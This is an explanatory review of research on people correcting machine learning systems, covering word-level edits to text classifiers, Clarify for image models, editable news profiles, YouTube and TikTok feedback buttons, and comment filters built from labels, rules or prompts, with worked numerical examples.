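### Editing by simulated users

Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations to see whether the result depended on their setup. Simulated users chose which changes to keep based on the emotional strength of the words, the development score, or the mixture the practitioners had used. They deleted words, replaced single words with phrases, or worked through the most badly misclassified documents. The simulations covered movie reviews, tweets and spam, with three dataset sizes, three learning algorithms and four strengths of regularization, a setting that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Each run continued until 1,000 proposed changes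 in a row had failed.

None of the three ways of deciding had a reliable effect on test performance. The mixture did no less harm than either extreme, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Over-confidence and over-reliance plausibly explain individual bad edits, but the simulations don't show that avoiding either one would produce a better model.

Editing slightly improved the movie-review models but made the tweet and spam models worse. It tended to help with 500 labeled examples and hurt with 5,000. Editing could also help models trained with very strong regularization, but only because the regularization had made them poor to begin with. In every case, dataset size affected final performance more than editing did, and Wu and colleagues suggest that labeling more data may be a better use of people's time.

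This fits with the better results from EluciDebug and from Smith-Renner and colleagues. When a classifier has been trained on only ten messages, a person who supplies the word "goalie" adds information it could not have learned from them. In Wu and colleagues' second experiment, people could only remove words from a list that the training data had already shown to be informative, so their changes could help the classifier only a little but could harm it considerably.

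Wu and colleagues studied only one activity, choosing words and phrases, in simple classification tasks, and they do not claim that interactive machine learning fails in general. Their participants worked on an artificial problem and might have paid more attention to performance if the model had been their own. They saw only scores and snippets, with no explanation of how the model used a word. The measure of emotional strength was rough, since its dictionary rated "Oscar" as neutral, although the word is usually praise in a movie review. The system treated every deletion as a command, so it could not compensate for a bad one.

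### Using people's words more cautiously

Wu and colleagues suggest treating edits as uncertain evidence instead. Wong, Oberst and colleagues had already tried a gentler way of using people's words in *End-User Feature Labeling* (2011). They asked 43 people with no background in machine learning to read 24 documents on four topics and highlight anything that would help a computer recognize each topic. Participants highlighted about 32 features each in twelve minutes. Around 40 percent of these were new to the system, including phrases such as "space shuttle" and combinations such as "cold" with "flu".

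The researchers' algorithm fits a small model for every new document, giving more influence to the labeled documents most similar to it, rather than fixing a weight for each highlighted word. If the new document contains words the user has linked to medicine, the labeled medical documents count as more similar and the others as less so. The labeled documents still determine what the model learns, so a badly chosen word can do only limited damage.

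With participants' own words, this algorithm classified documents better than it did without them, and better than a competing method given the same words. It also improved the classifier for more participants, and its failures were milder. The gains were smaller than with ideal words, which the researchers chose by computing information gain over the whole collection, including the test documents. That standard is demanding but also odd, because the most informative word for medicine was "writes", which no participant picked. The word was probably common because of how people in that discussion group quoted each other, so someone teaching a classifier to recognize medicine elsewhere would be right to leave it out.

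Another problem, which caution about bad words doesn't solve, arises when people have already seen what the system learned. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) call this double use of data in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. If a system displays its estimate that a word matters and the user agrees, a simple algorithm counts that agreement as new evidence, although the user may only be repeating what was on the screen. The system then gives more weight to patterns that appeared in the training data by chance.

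Their remedy is to estimate what the user knew beforehand, by dividing out the part the system had already shown:

odds from the user's own knowledge = odds of the user's answer ÷ odds of the system's estimate

The odds of a probability q are q ÷ (1 − q). Suppose the system displays a 70 percent probability that "sturdy" matters, which is odds of about 2.3. If the user leaves the slider at 70 percent, dividing the user's odds by the displayed odds gives 1, which means no new information. A system that treated the answer as independent evidence would instead raise its estimate to about 84 percent. If the user moves the slider down to 60 percent, the ratio is about 0.64, which counts as evidence against the word even though the answer is above half.

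Daee and colleagues recruited 48 people to judge how relevant 70 words and phrases were for predicting the star ratings of kitchen products, and analyzed the answers of 45. The system trained on 500 reviews and was tested on 4,649. People answered with sliders, which started at zero for 23 of them and at the system's own estimates for the other 22. Seeing the estimates apparently pulled people's answers toward them. For example, the system gave "heavy" a 20 percent chance of being relevant. People who saw this estimate answered 36 percent on average, while people who didn't answered 52 percent. "Heavy" was one of the ten words on which the two groups differed most, so the typical effect was smaller.

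Using the answers directly reduced the average squared error on test reviews from 1.835 to 1.749 for people who had not seen the estimates and to 1.744 for people who had, so showing the estimates did no visible harm. Correcting for what the second group had seen reduced the error further, to 1.705, and helped with all 22 participants.

People's judgments about words improved predictions on held-out reviews even with 500 training examples, which is also a counterexample to any broad reading of Wu and colleagues' result. One reason may be that people gave probabilities, which the system weighed against the data, and could skip words they were unsure about. The correction assumes that people combine the system's estimate with their own knowledge in a mathematically ideal way. But ten of the 22 people said they had not considered the estimates much, so the correction may have discounted their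 own knowledge.

### Describing a pattern of mistakes

Wu and colleagues also recommend asking people for input at a higher level than individual words. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) does this with image classifiers. Users look at the images in one class that the model gets right and those it gets wrong, then complete the sentence: "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." For a model that confuses red squares with ovals, the answer might be "red". Clarify then finds the images that fit the description using CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image. It shows users how the description divides the images, with a score for how well it separates mistakes from correct answers, so they can try other wording.

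The system then retrains the last layer of the classifier. It divides the training images in that class into those that fit the description and those that don't, and minimizes the larger of the two groups' average losses:

loss = max(average loss on images that fit, average loss on images that don't)

Suppose 90 pictures of waterbirds show water and have an average loss of 0.1, while 10 show land and have an average loss of 1.5. A change that brings these losses to 0.3 and 0.5 raises the overall average from 0.24 to 0.32, so ordinary training would avoid it. Clarify would accept it because the larger loss falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

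Twenty-six non-experts tried Clarify on two datasets, spending less than three minutes on each. Models trained on one dataset tend to classify birds by the background, and models trained on the other classify people in photos as blond or not partly by gender. The table gives the percentage of test images that models classified correctly, overall and for the group on which they did worst.

| | Birds, worst group | Birds, overall | Hair, worst group | Hair, overall |
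|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Training that balances the classes | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, average non-expert | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best non-expert | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |

A short description clearly helped with hair color. For birds, the average user gained 6 points in the worst group but lost 12 overall, which is worthwhile only if failures in that group are especially serious. The results also somewhat overstate how well non-experts did, because the researchers retrained a model on each person's descriptions and reported the best one. A user choosing among several phrases would have only the score on the screen as a guide.

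Several participants also noticed that models often misclassified people with darker or bleached blond hair, a pattern the researchers had not been looking for. Finding such patterns is a good use of human judgment because one phrase can cover many training images. The researchers also used Clarify on ImageNet, a large standard collection of images, and found 31 such patterns, including a failure to recognize sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the affected images from 21.1 to 28.7 percent and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. An automated method for finding such patterns produced descriptions that didn't improve the model.

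### Models that ignore their corrections

Because corrections can do harm, an obvious response is to train models that are harmed less by them. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) found a problem with judging models by how little corrections harm them. They studied image models that first predict concepts a person can check, such as the shape and margin of a lump in a breast ultrasound, and then use those concepts to predict whether the lump is malignant. A radiologist who sees a wrong concept can correct it before the model makes its final prediction.

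A correction can raise or lower the loss on the final prediction. Lai and colleagues average the increases and the decreases separately, calling them harm and useful gain:

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 0.7, and one correction raises it by 0.2 while another lowers it by 0.6. Averaged over the two corrections, the harm is 0.1 and the gain is 0.3, so the average loss after correction is 0.5. A model that responds half as strongly has half the harm, but its average loss after correction is 0.6. A model that ignores every correction has no harm, but its loss stays at 0.7.

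In the ultrasound experiments, Lai and colleagues compared models trained to do well on average after correction with models trained to do well in the worst case. Both started from the same prediction, so any difference had to come from how the models responded to corrections. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced harm but reduced useful gain by more. On the largest public dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073.

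Corrections can also appear to harm a model less because its predictions were worse before correction. In experiments on identifying birds, the researchers trained models with a penalty for harmful corrections, using 80 sets of concepts. The penalty reduced harm for all 80 sets, but the loss after correction was also higher for all 80. Almost all of that extra loss was present before anyone made a correction.

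The 21 ultrasound comparisons share data and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies. The models were poor at predicting the concepts. In a separate test on 146 cases, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The corrections came from experts' recorded annotations, so the results don't show how radiologists would behave while using such a system.

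The same check applies to text classifiers that treat users' words as hints, since the easiest way to withstand bad hints is to give little weight to any hints. Wong and colleagues' algorithm roughly passes, because it made fewer participants' classifiers worse and had the higher average score. But of the three learning algorithms in Wu and colleagues' simulations, logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from each word, changed the least in response to editing and was the only one that editing reliably made worse.

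## News and video recommenders whose users correct them

A recommender ranks news stories, videos or other items by how likely a particular person is to want them. It works much like a text classifier but learns mostly from what people read and watch, which few of them intend as teaching. A user who deletes an interest or presses "Not interested" therefore adds one deliberate correction to a large amount of unintended training data, and may add more unintended data by reading or watching something the next day.

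### A profile made of keywords

YourNews, an experimental news site from the University of Pittsburgh, showed readers what it had learned about them and let them change it (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, 2007). The site collected stories from 62 news feeds and kept separate profiles for eight topics, such as health and national news. Each profile was a list of the 100 highest-weighted words in the stories a reader had opened. A word got a high weight if it was frequent in those stories and rare in others.

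The words appeared in a panel beside the news, with words that had more weight in larger type. One click crossed a word out so that it no longer counted, and another click restored it. Readers could also add their own words. The site re-ranked the stories immediately after every change.

To rank a story, YourNews compared its word weights with those in the profile, using a measure called cosine similarity:

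similarity = (sum of profile weight × story weight over all words) ÷ (length of profile × length of story)

The "length" here is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Dividing by it keeps a story from scoring higher just because it has more words. The similarity is 0 when the profile and the story share no words, and 1 when they contain the same words in the same proportions.

Suppose a reader is following an outbreak of food poisoning and has a profile that weights "coli" at 3, "spinach" at 2 and "food" at 1. The profile's length is √(9 + 4 + 1), or 3.74. If an outbreak report contains only "coli" and "food", each with a weight of 1, its length is 1.41 and its similarity to the profile is (3 + 1) ÷ (3.74 × 1.41) = 0.76. The reader decides that "food" is too vague and deletes it from the profile.

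| Story | Words in it | Similarity before | Similarity after deleting "food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak report | coli, food | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Spinach recall | spinach, food | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Spinach recipe | spinach | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Restaurant review | food | 0.27 | 0 |

The restaurant review drops to zero, as the reader wanted. But both relevant stories lose points, because "food" was part of the evidence for them. The recipe gains slightly and overtakes the recall, since "spinach" now makes up more of the profile. In a list of hundreds of stories, a reader would easily notice that the restaurant reviews had gone but could miss a recall that had slipped off the first screen.

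### Ten students and two reports

Ahn and colleagues asked ten graduate students to act as information analysts and collect news for reports on school shootings and contaminated food. Each student could edit the profile for one topic. For the other, they used a version of the site that recommended news the same way but hid the profile. The students saw the news as it stood on October 6, 2006 in one session and October 15 in another, and had 15 minutes per topic in each.

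Editing made the recommendations worse. Ahn and colleagues report that in the second session, precision near the top of the list was above 0.9 when the profile was hidden. With editing, the students' individual scores for the top 20 stories averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. The reports also suffered:

| | Profile hidden | Profile editable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of collected stories that were relevant | 0.87 | 0.75 |
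| Share of main events covered, contaminated food | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Share of main events covered, school shootings | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Confidence that the site could find useful news (out of 5) | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Sense of control (out of 5) | 2.90 | 3.25 |
| Overall experience (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.90 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that people prefer a system whose workings they can see and control. The ratings tended to favor such a system, but none of the differences between the two versions was statistically significant, and confidence ratings were identical. The ratings do show that students did not notice how much worse their recommendations had become. Their enthusiasm for adding words fell from 4.1 in the first session to 2.9 in the second, and many said in interviews that they had expected their edits to have more effect.

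Students who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. On the school shootings topic, two students changed nothing and scored 0.94 and 1.00, while one deleted 15 words, added one and scored 0.30. Ahn and colleagues estimate that a deletion did about four times as much harm as an addition, but they had only five students per topic. Poor recommendations could also have led students to edit more, though that doesn't explain why the editable version did worse overall.

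YourNews kept recommending stories that repeated what students already knew, and Ahn and colleagues suspect that some students deleted words to push those stories down. But a new story about an outbreak uses largely the same words as an old story about it, so deleting them hides both. The students needed a way to ask for something new on the same subject, which they couldn't do with a list of keywords.

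An earlier study by Waern, which Ahn and colleagues cite, found that editing improved poor or incomplete profiles but typically harmed good ones, and that people couldn't tell which kind they had. Edits in that study took effect only with the next delivery of news. Ahn and colleagues showed the effect at once, hoping that readers would learn from their mistakes, but readers didn't. Their experiment also left editing little room to help, because students spent a session reading about one assigned subject, which gave the site an unusually clear record of what they wanted. Someone who reads about several subjects at once, or shares an account, would probably start with a worse profile and gain more from editing it.

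The same group tried letting people edit examples instead of words. In *NewsMe* (2007), Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky describe a site where readers put stories on a "tracked" list or a blacklist and could later move or remove them. Twenty students used it, and on average its recommendations were not clearly better or worse than those of a version that tracked every story a student opened. Few students revised their lists, and the two who made the most changes had the least precise recommendations for their topics both times the researchers measured. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the result gives no reason to think that examples are safer to edit than words.

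### Profiles written in sentences

A language model can describe a person's interests in sentences, which are easier to dispute than a list of a hundred weighted words. In *Co-Authoring the Self* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues tested such descriptions for eight weeks on MovieLens, a movie recommendation site. A model used each user's ratings to write short summaries of what they had enjoyed recently, what they had enjoyed over the years and what they had disliked. Users could rewrite any part of these summaries.

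Of 1,775 active users, 216 edited the summary of their tastes at least once. They left nearly two-thirds of the sentences about long-term favorites unchanged but deleted or completely rewrote more than half of those about dislikes. One summary said the user disliked movies by Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton and Michael Moore, a grouping that seems to reflect their shared first name more than the user's taste. Another user replaced a sentence about disliking strong female characters with "Reality TV is garbage".

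The researchers had checked 100 sets of summaries against the movie data behind them and judged 98 percent to be accurate. Users still objected, sometimes because the data itself was misleading. One explained that they watched movies with other people and rated them afterwards, so the ratings reflected other people's choices. Only the user can correct this kind of fault in a profile, because checking the profile against the ratings would not reveal it.

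However, the edits did not affect the recommendations. MovieLens included a user's edited text only in the instructions for the next summary, so the trial can't show whether people edit sentences more successfully than keywords. People who edited viewed and rated more movies than those who didn't, even after Sun and colleagues adjusted for earlier activity. But users chose whether to edit, and the comparison group included people who never opened the page. Editing declined after the second week, which Sun and colleagues read as a sign that the summaries and the users were converging, though users may also have just lost interest.

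### A placebo button on YouTube

Large video platforms don't show users a profile to edit. YouTube offers buttons instead, and users can see the effect of pressing one only in their later recommendations. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested four of these buttons with 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022.

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. The extension assigned each person to a group at random. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the site's own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. In a placebo group, the button sent nothing. People in this group also used it to reject videos they disliked, so their later recommendations show what YouTube would have offered without the feedback.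 The remaining volunteers saw no extra button, which let Mozilla measure whether an easier button led to more feedback.

Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. It counted the later recommendation as bad if the two videos were too similar. For example, one volunteer rejected a list of scary movie endings, and YouTube then recommended a list of scary opening scenes from the same channel. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgments estimated whether the videos in the rest of the 163 million pairs were too similar.

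The results compare each button with the placebo:

share prevented = 1 − (bad recommendation rate with the button ÷ bad recommendation rate with the placebo)

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent. So for every 100 bad recommendations the placebo group got, people using "Don't recommend channel" would have got 57.

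These figures come from pairs that the assistants judged, most of which Mozilla had picked to cover the full range from probably harmless to probably bad. Bad pairs were much rarer in the data as a whole, at about 2.3 percent in the placebo group according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. This doesn't undermine the comparison between buttons, but it means the typical volunteer's feed was not full of rejected material.

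A YouTube spokesperson objected to the premise in a statement that 9to5Google reproduced. The spokesperson said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had ignored how the system works. The objection has some merit, since someone who rejects one clip from a news program may still want the next one, and Mozilla concedes that a single rejection needn't suppress a whole topic forever. Tubefilter (2022) adds that people who install such an extension may not be typical YouTube users, and that Firefox competes with Google's browser.

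The objection doesn't apply to "Don't recommend channel", the button with the plainest meaning. In the placebo group, about 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The button cut this to about 0.1 percent, but a user would expect zero. Mozilla could not rule out that some people had gone back to the channel through a search, but thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

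Volunteers also complained that rejected material came back. One wrote that the algorithm "seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". Mozilla's measurements don't support the idea that the system generally forgets, since the buttons' effect did not change significantly over time and bad recommendations became rarer in all groups. Buttons that had only a weak effect from the start would give users much the same impression.

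People gave more feedback when giving it was easier. Those with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. A few very active users made that difference unreliable, but among people who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The same button, pressed forty times

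In August 2022, shortly after Mozilla's study ended, Liu, Wu and Resnick found that "Not interested" worked very well (*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, 2023). They used 140 automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. It then repeated one corrective action 40 times, such as pressing "Not interested" on a homepage video from the topic whenever there was one.

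| Action | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: drop in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Removal from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones |

Each result in the right-hand column averages the four topics, with five accounts per topic and ten homepage videos per account. For the accounts that had watched criticism of religion, "Not interested" reduced the topic from 42 percent of the homepage to 2 percent, or from 21 videos to one. The topics' share didn't change significantly on accounts that only refreshed the page, so the topics weren't declining on their own.

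The two studies probably differ so much because they measured different uses of the buttons. In Mozilla's study, volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each on average, on whatever subjects annoyed them, and went on watching YouTube as usual. The automated accounts pressed the same button repeatedly on one topic and watched nothing that could contradict that feedback. Mozilla's main figures also include the videos listed beside the one being watched, where Mozilla found weaker effects and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any action.

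None of this fully explains why "Not interested" came last in one study and first in the other. One possible reason is that blocking a channel has most of its effect at once, while "Not interested" gradually counts against a topic. The results from the automated accounts fit this explanation fairly well. After those accounts blocked channels, nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from channels they had not yet blocked, whereas "Not interested" also reduced recommendations from channels they had never rejected. Users may therefore need different buttons for removing a prolific channel and for removing a subject.

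Removing videos from the watch history is the closest of these actions to retraction, because it withdraws earlier evidence instead of adding counterevidence. Forty removals should have cleared everything an account had watched in the first phase. Videos on the alt-right and the political left then disappeared from the homepage. But videos criticizing religion fell only from 32 to 24 percent of the homepage, still above the 11 percent they made up before any account had watched them. With so few accounts, that difference could be noise, or YouTube may keep some of what it inferred from a video after the user removes it from the history.

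In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, about 44 percent didn't know about "Not interested" and 65 percent didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". People who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" more effective than "Not interested", at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.4. This matches Mozilla's ranking but not the one from the automated accounts, perhaps because real people, including Mozilla's volunteers, press these buttons only occasionally.

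### Topics that return on TikTok

TikTok's main feed depends even more on watching, since people use it by swiping from one video to the next. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to isolate the effect of a user's choices by copying one account's viewing history to new accounts. They recorded the viewing data that the app sent to TikTok from the first account, then sent the same data from the new ones. The copies got similar recommendations, so any later difference had to come from what each copy did next or from chance.

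In their first comparison, TikTok had already learned to show cooking videos to every account. Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for accounts that skipped it and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for accounts that had never watched cooking. The button worked even though these accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, which also signaled interest to TikTok.

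Kaplan and colleagues then ran fifteen longer experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did in ten of them, with no clear difference in the other five. For the final 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic while others continued to reject or skip it. Where accounts had only skipped, the topic returned in all five cooking experiments, four of the five on fitness and two of the five on sports betting. It returned less often for accounts that had used the button, but still did for some.

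Whether that is a failure depends on what users mean by "Not Interested". If they mean that they aren't in the mood for a topic, the feed should follow their behavior when their mood changes. But someone trying to stop gambling may press it to keep gambling videos away even when they are later tempted to watch them. TikTok seems to treat it as evidence that later watching can outweigh. The experiment doesn't show how much the earlier rejection still affects the feed, because Kaplan and colleagues compared the accounts that returned to the topic with ones that kept rejecting it. Comparing them with accounts that had never rejected the topic would show whether an earlier rejection makes it return more slowly.

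Automated accounts make comparisons like these possible, but they behave far more consistently than people do. Platforms also change, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings stayed valid only briefly. The exact percentages for either platform may already be out of date. The finding that repeated, explicit rejection can work is better supported, since two teams reached it on two platforms.

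### Asking for a feed in words

Since late 2025, YouTube has been trying a control that could let users make requests they can't make with its buttons. Users type a description of what they want to see, and YouTube builds a feed to match, which they can change by editing the text. Thurrott's *YouTube Launches AI-Powered Custom Feed in the US* quotes an example from YouTube's announcement, "help me unwind after work with guided meditations under 10 minutes". With a control like this, the students who used YourNews could have asked for new developments in a story they already knew.

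YouTube's first test was meant to "update your existing Home feed recommendations", according to Tubefilter's *More AI*. In the version YouTube later released in the United States, the description creates a separate feed, and the ordinary one stays a click away. Social Media Today reports that YouTube widened the test in May 2026 and then let people keep up to eight feeds, with unused ones expiring after a few weeks.

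Keeping the feeds separate limits the damage from a badly worded request, since a user can abandon it and return to the Home feed. But the feeds can still affect each other. The custom feed takes account of what a person has watched before, as the German outlet heise explains in *YouTube: New homepage can be personalized via prompt*. Videos watched in a custom feed also go into the normal watch history and may influence the Home feed, according to YouTube's help page. Someone who spends a week on a true crime feed and then deletes the request would also have to remove the videos from their history to undo any effect on the Home feed.

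The audits by Mozilla, Liu and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues all tested buttons, so they don't measure how faithfully a feed follows a written request. Sun and colleagues cite research in which written profiles improved predictions of people's movie and book choices, but those tests used recorded data, not a live feed. Researchers could test written requests on a live feed with copied accounts like the ones on TikTok. They could give one copy a request for no sports betting, press "Not interested" on betting videos in a second and leave a third alone, then count the betting videos each one gets. They could then delete the request and check whether that copy's feed goes back to matching the untouched copy's.

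## Comment filters built from labels, rules or prompts

People can tell software what to filter by writing a request, as with YouTube's custom feed, by labeling examples, or by listing the words they don't want to see. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to teach the same filter in all three ways. The participants imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral and having to remove unwanted comments.

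### Three systems for the same task

The comments came from three videos by The Young Turks, a left-leaning news show. Before building a filter, each person labeled 100 comments "keep" or "remove". The experiment used these labels as a separate test set for each person because people disagreed about what to remove. For half of the comments, no more than 75 percent of people agreed on the label. On average, a person marked 35 of the 100 for removal.

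Everyone then used the systems in random order for 15 minutes each, not counting time spent waiting for the computer. The researchers saved each person's filter every 30 seconds and scored it on that person's test set.

In the label system, people marked more comments "keep" or "remove". The software converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the labels. It then selected the comments with the least certain predictions for people to label.

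The rule system did not learn. A rule removed any comment that contained a phrase from the user's list. Users could also require a phrase from a second list, or add exceptions. The software matched variants such as "coooool" and suggested similar phrases.

In the prompt system, people described a kind of unwanted comment in ordinary language and could add examples. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 then judged whether each comment fit the description.

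### What the prompts gained

The table shows how far apart the methods were after 15 minutes, on average.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | 0.001 | −0.023 | 0.232 | 0.105 |
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.205 | 0.141 |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | 0.097 | −0.027 | 0.036 |

Prompts had clearly better recall and F1 than either alternative, and rules had better precision than labels. Chance could explain the other differences.

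Prompts found many more unwanted comments, but accuracy hardly changed because they also removed more comments that people wanted to keep. With 35 unwanted comments in a typical test set, an extra 0.232 of recall means catching about eight more. For accuracy to stay about the same, the prompts must also have wrongly removed about eight more. This is a rough calculation from averages. Wang and colleagues favored F1, on which prompts scored higher, over accuracy because unwanted comments were the minority. That is reasonable, but F1 does not count comments that were correctly kept.

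Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the user. One participant said that seeing unwanted content was far worse than missing an extra post, while another preferred to let more through to avoid an echo chamber. Someone who shares the second view has little reason to choose prompts for their F1 score. Prompts could still suit them if the comments are abusive, because participants looked at only 53 comments on average while writing prompts, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels. Participants had no clear favorite when they ranked the three systems for use in real life.

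### A fast start and a stall

Prompt filters reached 95 percent of their best F1 score within about five minutes on average, then improved little. Rule filters started lower but kept improving, so prompts' F1 lead over rules shrank from 0.155 after five minutes to 0.133 after ten and 0.105 at the end. Prompts' lead over labels shrank much less, from 0.159 to 0.141.

Precision hardly improved over time with either prompts or rules. People tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing existing ones, which many found harder. In both systems, each rule or prompt removed comments independently of the others, so adding one could only make the filter broader.

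Suppose a filter removes 50 comments and is right about 30 of them, a precision of 60 percent. The user adds a category that removes ten more comments, six of them correctly. Recall rises, but precision stays at 60 percent, and the filter still removes the 20 comments it was already removing by mistake. An addition raises precision only if it is more precise than the existing filter, and even then it can't restore a comment that another rule removes. The non-experts who kept adding data to poor models had the same habit.

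Those who did try to narrow a prompt often found that the model interpreted their words too broadly. One person could not get it to distinguish minor insults from serious attacks, and another struggled to separate threats from comments that just used the word "shoot" or "kill". Some errors made no sense to them, which makes it hard to know what to edit next. One filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and another kept a comment that its user had pasted into the prompt as an example of what to remove.

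Wang and colleagues cite two 2023 studies by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues that found similar problems. In one, people designing a chatbot through prompts could reach about 80 percent of their goals but had great difficulty with the rest. In the other, people without AI expertise tried prompts opportunistically, which made steady progress difficult.

### One correction made three ways

A constructed example shows why a correction can be hard to get right with any of the methods. Suppose a filter is meant to remove threats but removes every comment about shooting, including "I shoot at the range every Sunday". The user notices this mistake and makes one correction:

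- In the label system, the user labels the comment "keep".
- In the rule system, the user adds "range" as an exception to the rule that removes "shoot" and "shot".
- In the prompt system, the user adds the sentence "Keep comments about hunting or target practice."

The simple learner from the earlier example, whose cutoff lies halfway between two averages, can stand in for the real classifier to show the effect of the label. Here it removes comments that score high for violence. With "remove" examples at 7, 8 and 9 and "keep" examples at 1, 2 and 3, the cutoff is 5. The comment about the range scores 6. Labeling it "keep" raises the average of the "keep" examples from 2 to 3 and the cutoff from 5 to 5.5.

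| Comment (violence score) | Right outcome | After the label | After the exception | After the new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I shoot at the range every Sunday" (6) | keep | removed | kept | probably kept |
| "We shot two deer this fall" (5.2) | keep | kept | removed | probably kept |
| "Come to the range and I'll shoot you" (9) | remove | removed | kept | uncertain |
| "Hope you get shot on your next hunt" (5.4) | remove | kept | removed | uncertain |

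With the label added, the filter still removes the comment that the user labeled, but it keeps the one about deer and also a threat. The exception applies exactly as written, so the filter keeps the comment about the range and also a threat that mentions one. The user can easily predict these side effects by searching for every comment containing "range". The new sentence probably fixes both harmless comments, including one the user never saw. But the model now also has an instruction to keep comments about hunting, and the last comment is both about hunting and a threat. The user has to run the filter to find out which instruction the model follows.

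A better correction would replace the original prompt with "Remove comments that threaten to hurt someone", which handles all four comments correctly. Participants tended to avoid this kind of narrowing. Adding the narrower prompt alongside the original would not help, because the original would still remove comments about shooting.

### Matching the method to the preference

People found labeling easiest when they had a sense of what they disliked but couldn't describe it. They also rated it less demanding and frustrating than the other methods. Labeling worked less well when they knew what they wanted. One person wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label, and another worried that the classifier might pick up on an irrelevant word, such as "Texas", that the examples happened to share.

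Prompts suited clear, general preferences, such as removing hate speech. One participant said that a rule would need all 1,000 offensive words, whereas with a prompt "I only need to think of 10 words". Rules suited preferences about a particular topic or event. Someone distressed by news of a bombing could list a few relevant words and be fairly sure that the filter would not remove comments about other subjects.

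The systems kept the three methods separate, but participants combined them. Some wrote prompts that worked like rules, listing insults such as "stupid, dumb, idiots" and hoping the model would catch misspellings without generalizing further. Others pasted misclassified comments into their prompts, which amounts to labeling. Four people put more than five examples in their prompts. One participant warned that the model "just gets confused" when many examples are very similar.

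These workarounds suggest that people need different methods at different stages. A person might label comments to discover a preference, then describe it in a prompt, and add a rule for a word the prompt keeps missing. The experiment didn't test such a combination, so it doesn't show whether the resulting filters would be better.

### From fifteen minutes to several weeks

A 15-minute limit favors the method that starts fastest. If prompts' lead over rules had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 20 more minutes, though rules would probably have stopped improving too. The participants also didn't have their own channels, and no new comments arrived during the study. In real use, a filter's owner would keep finding mistakes, and the topics viewers argue about would change.

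In *Promptimizer*, three of the same researchers (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) studied longer use by giving ten YouTube creators a tool called Puffin for three weeks. A Puffin filter consists of a general description and separate lists of what to catch and what not to catch. The user can pick one mistake and explain it, or review a pattern the software has found in several mistakes. Puffin then proposes specific edits and estimates how many mistakes each would fix or introduce.

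The creators made 41 filters, 23 for unwanted comments and 18 for comments they wanted to find, such as ideas for videos. Six of the ten were interested in continuing to use the tool. But the study required at least three revisions a week, so it doesn't show how often people would revise a filter by choice. The researchers also didn't measure the filters' accuracy in the field.

In a laboratory experiment, 16 people each guided three rounds of revision to a comment filter, and an automatic method revised the same starting filter three times using only their labels. Guided revision improved the filters, which suggests that a prompt that has stopped improving can still get better if software proposes the edits. But the automatic method did about equally well, so the gain didn't depend on people's guidance. All 16 participants preferred to guide the revisions, and they tended to believe that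 doing so had produced better filters. The researchers could not rule out that the participants' own effort had biased them.

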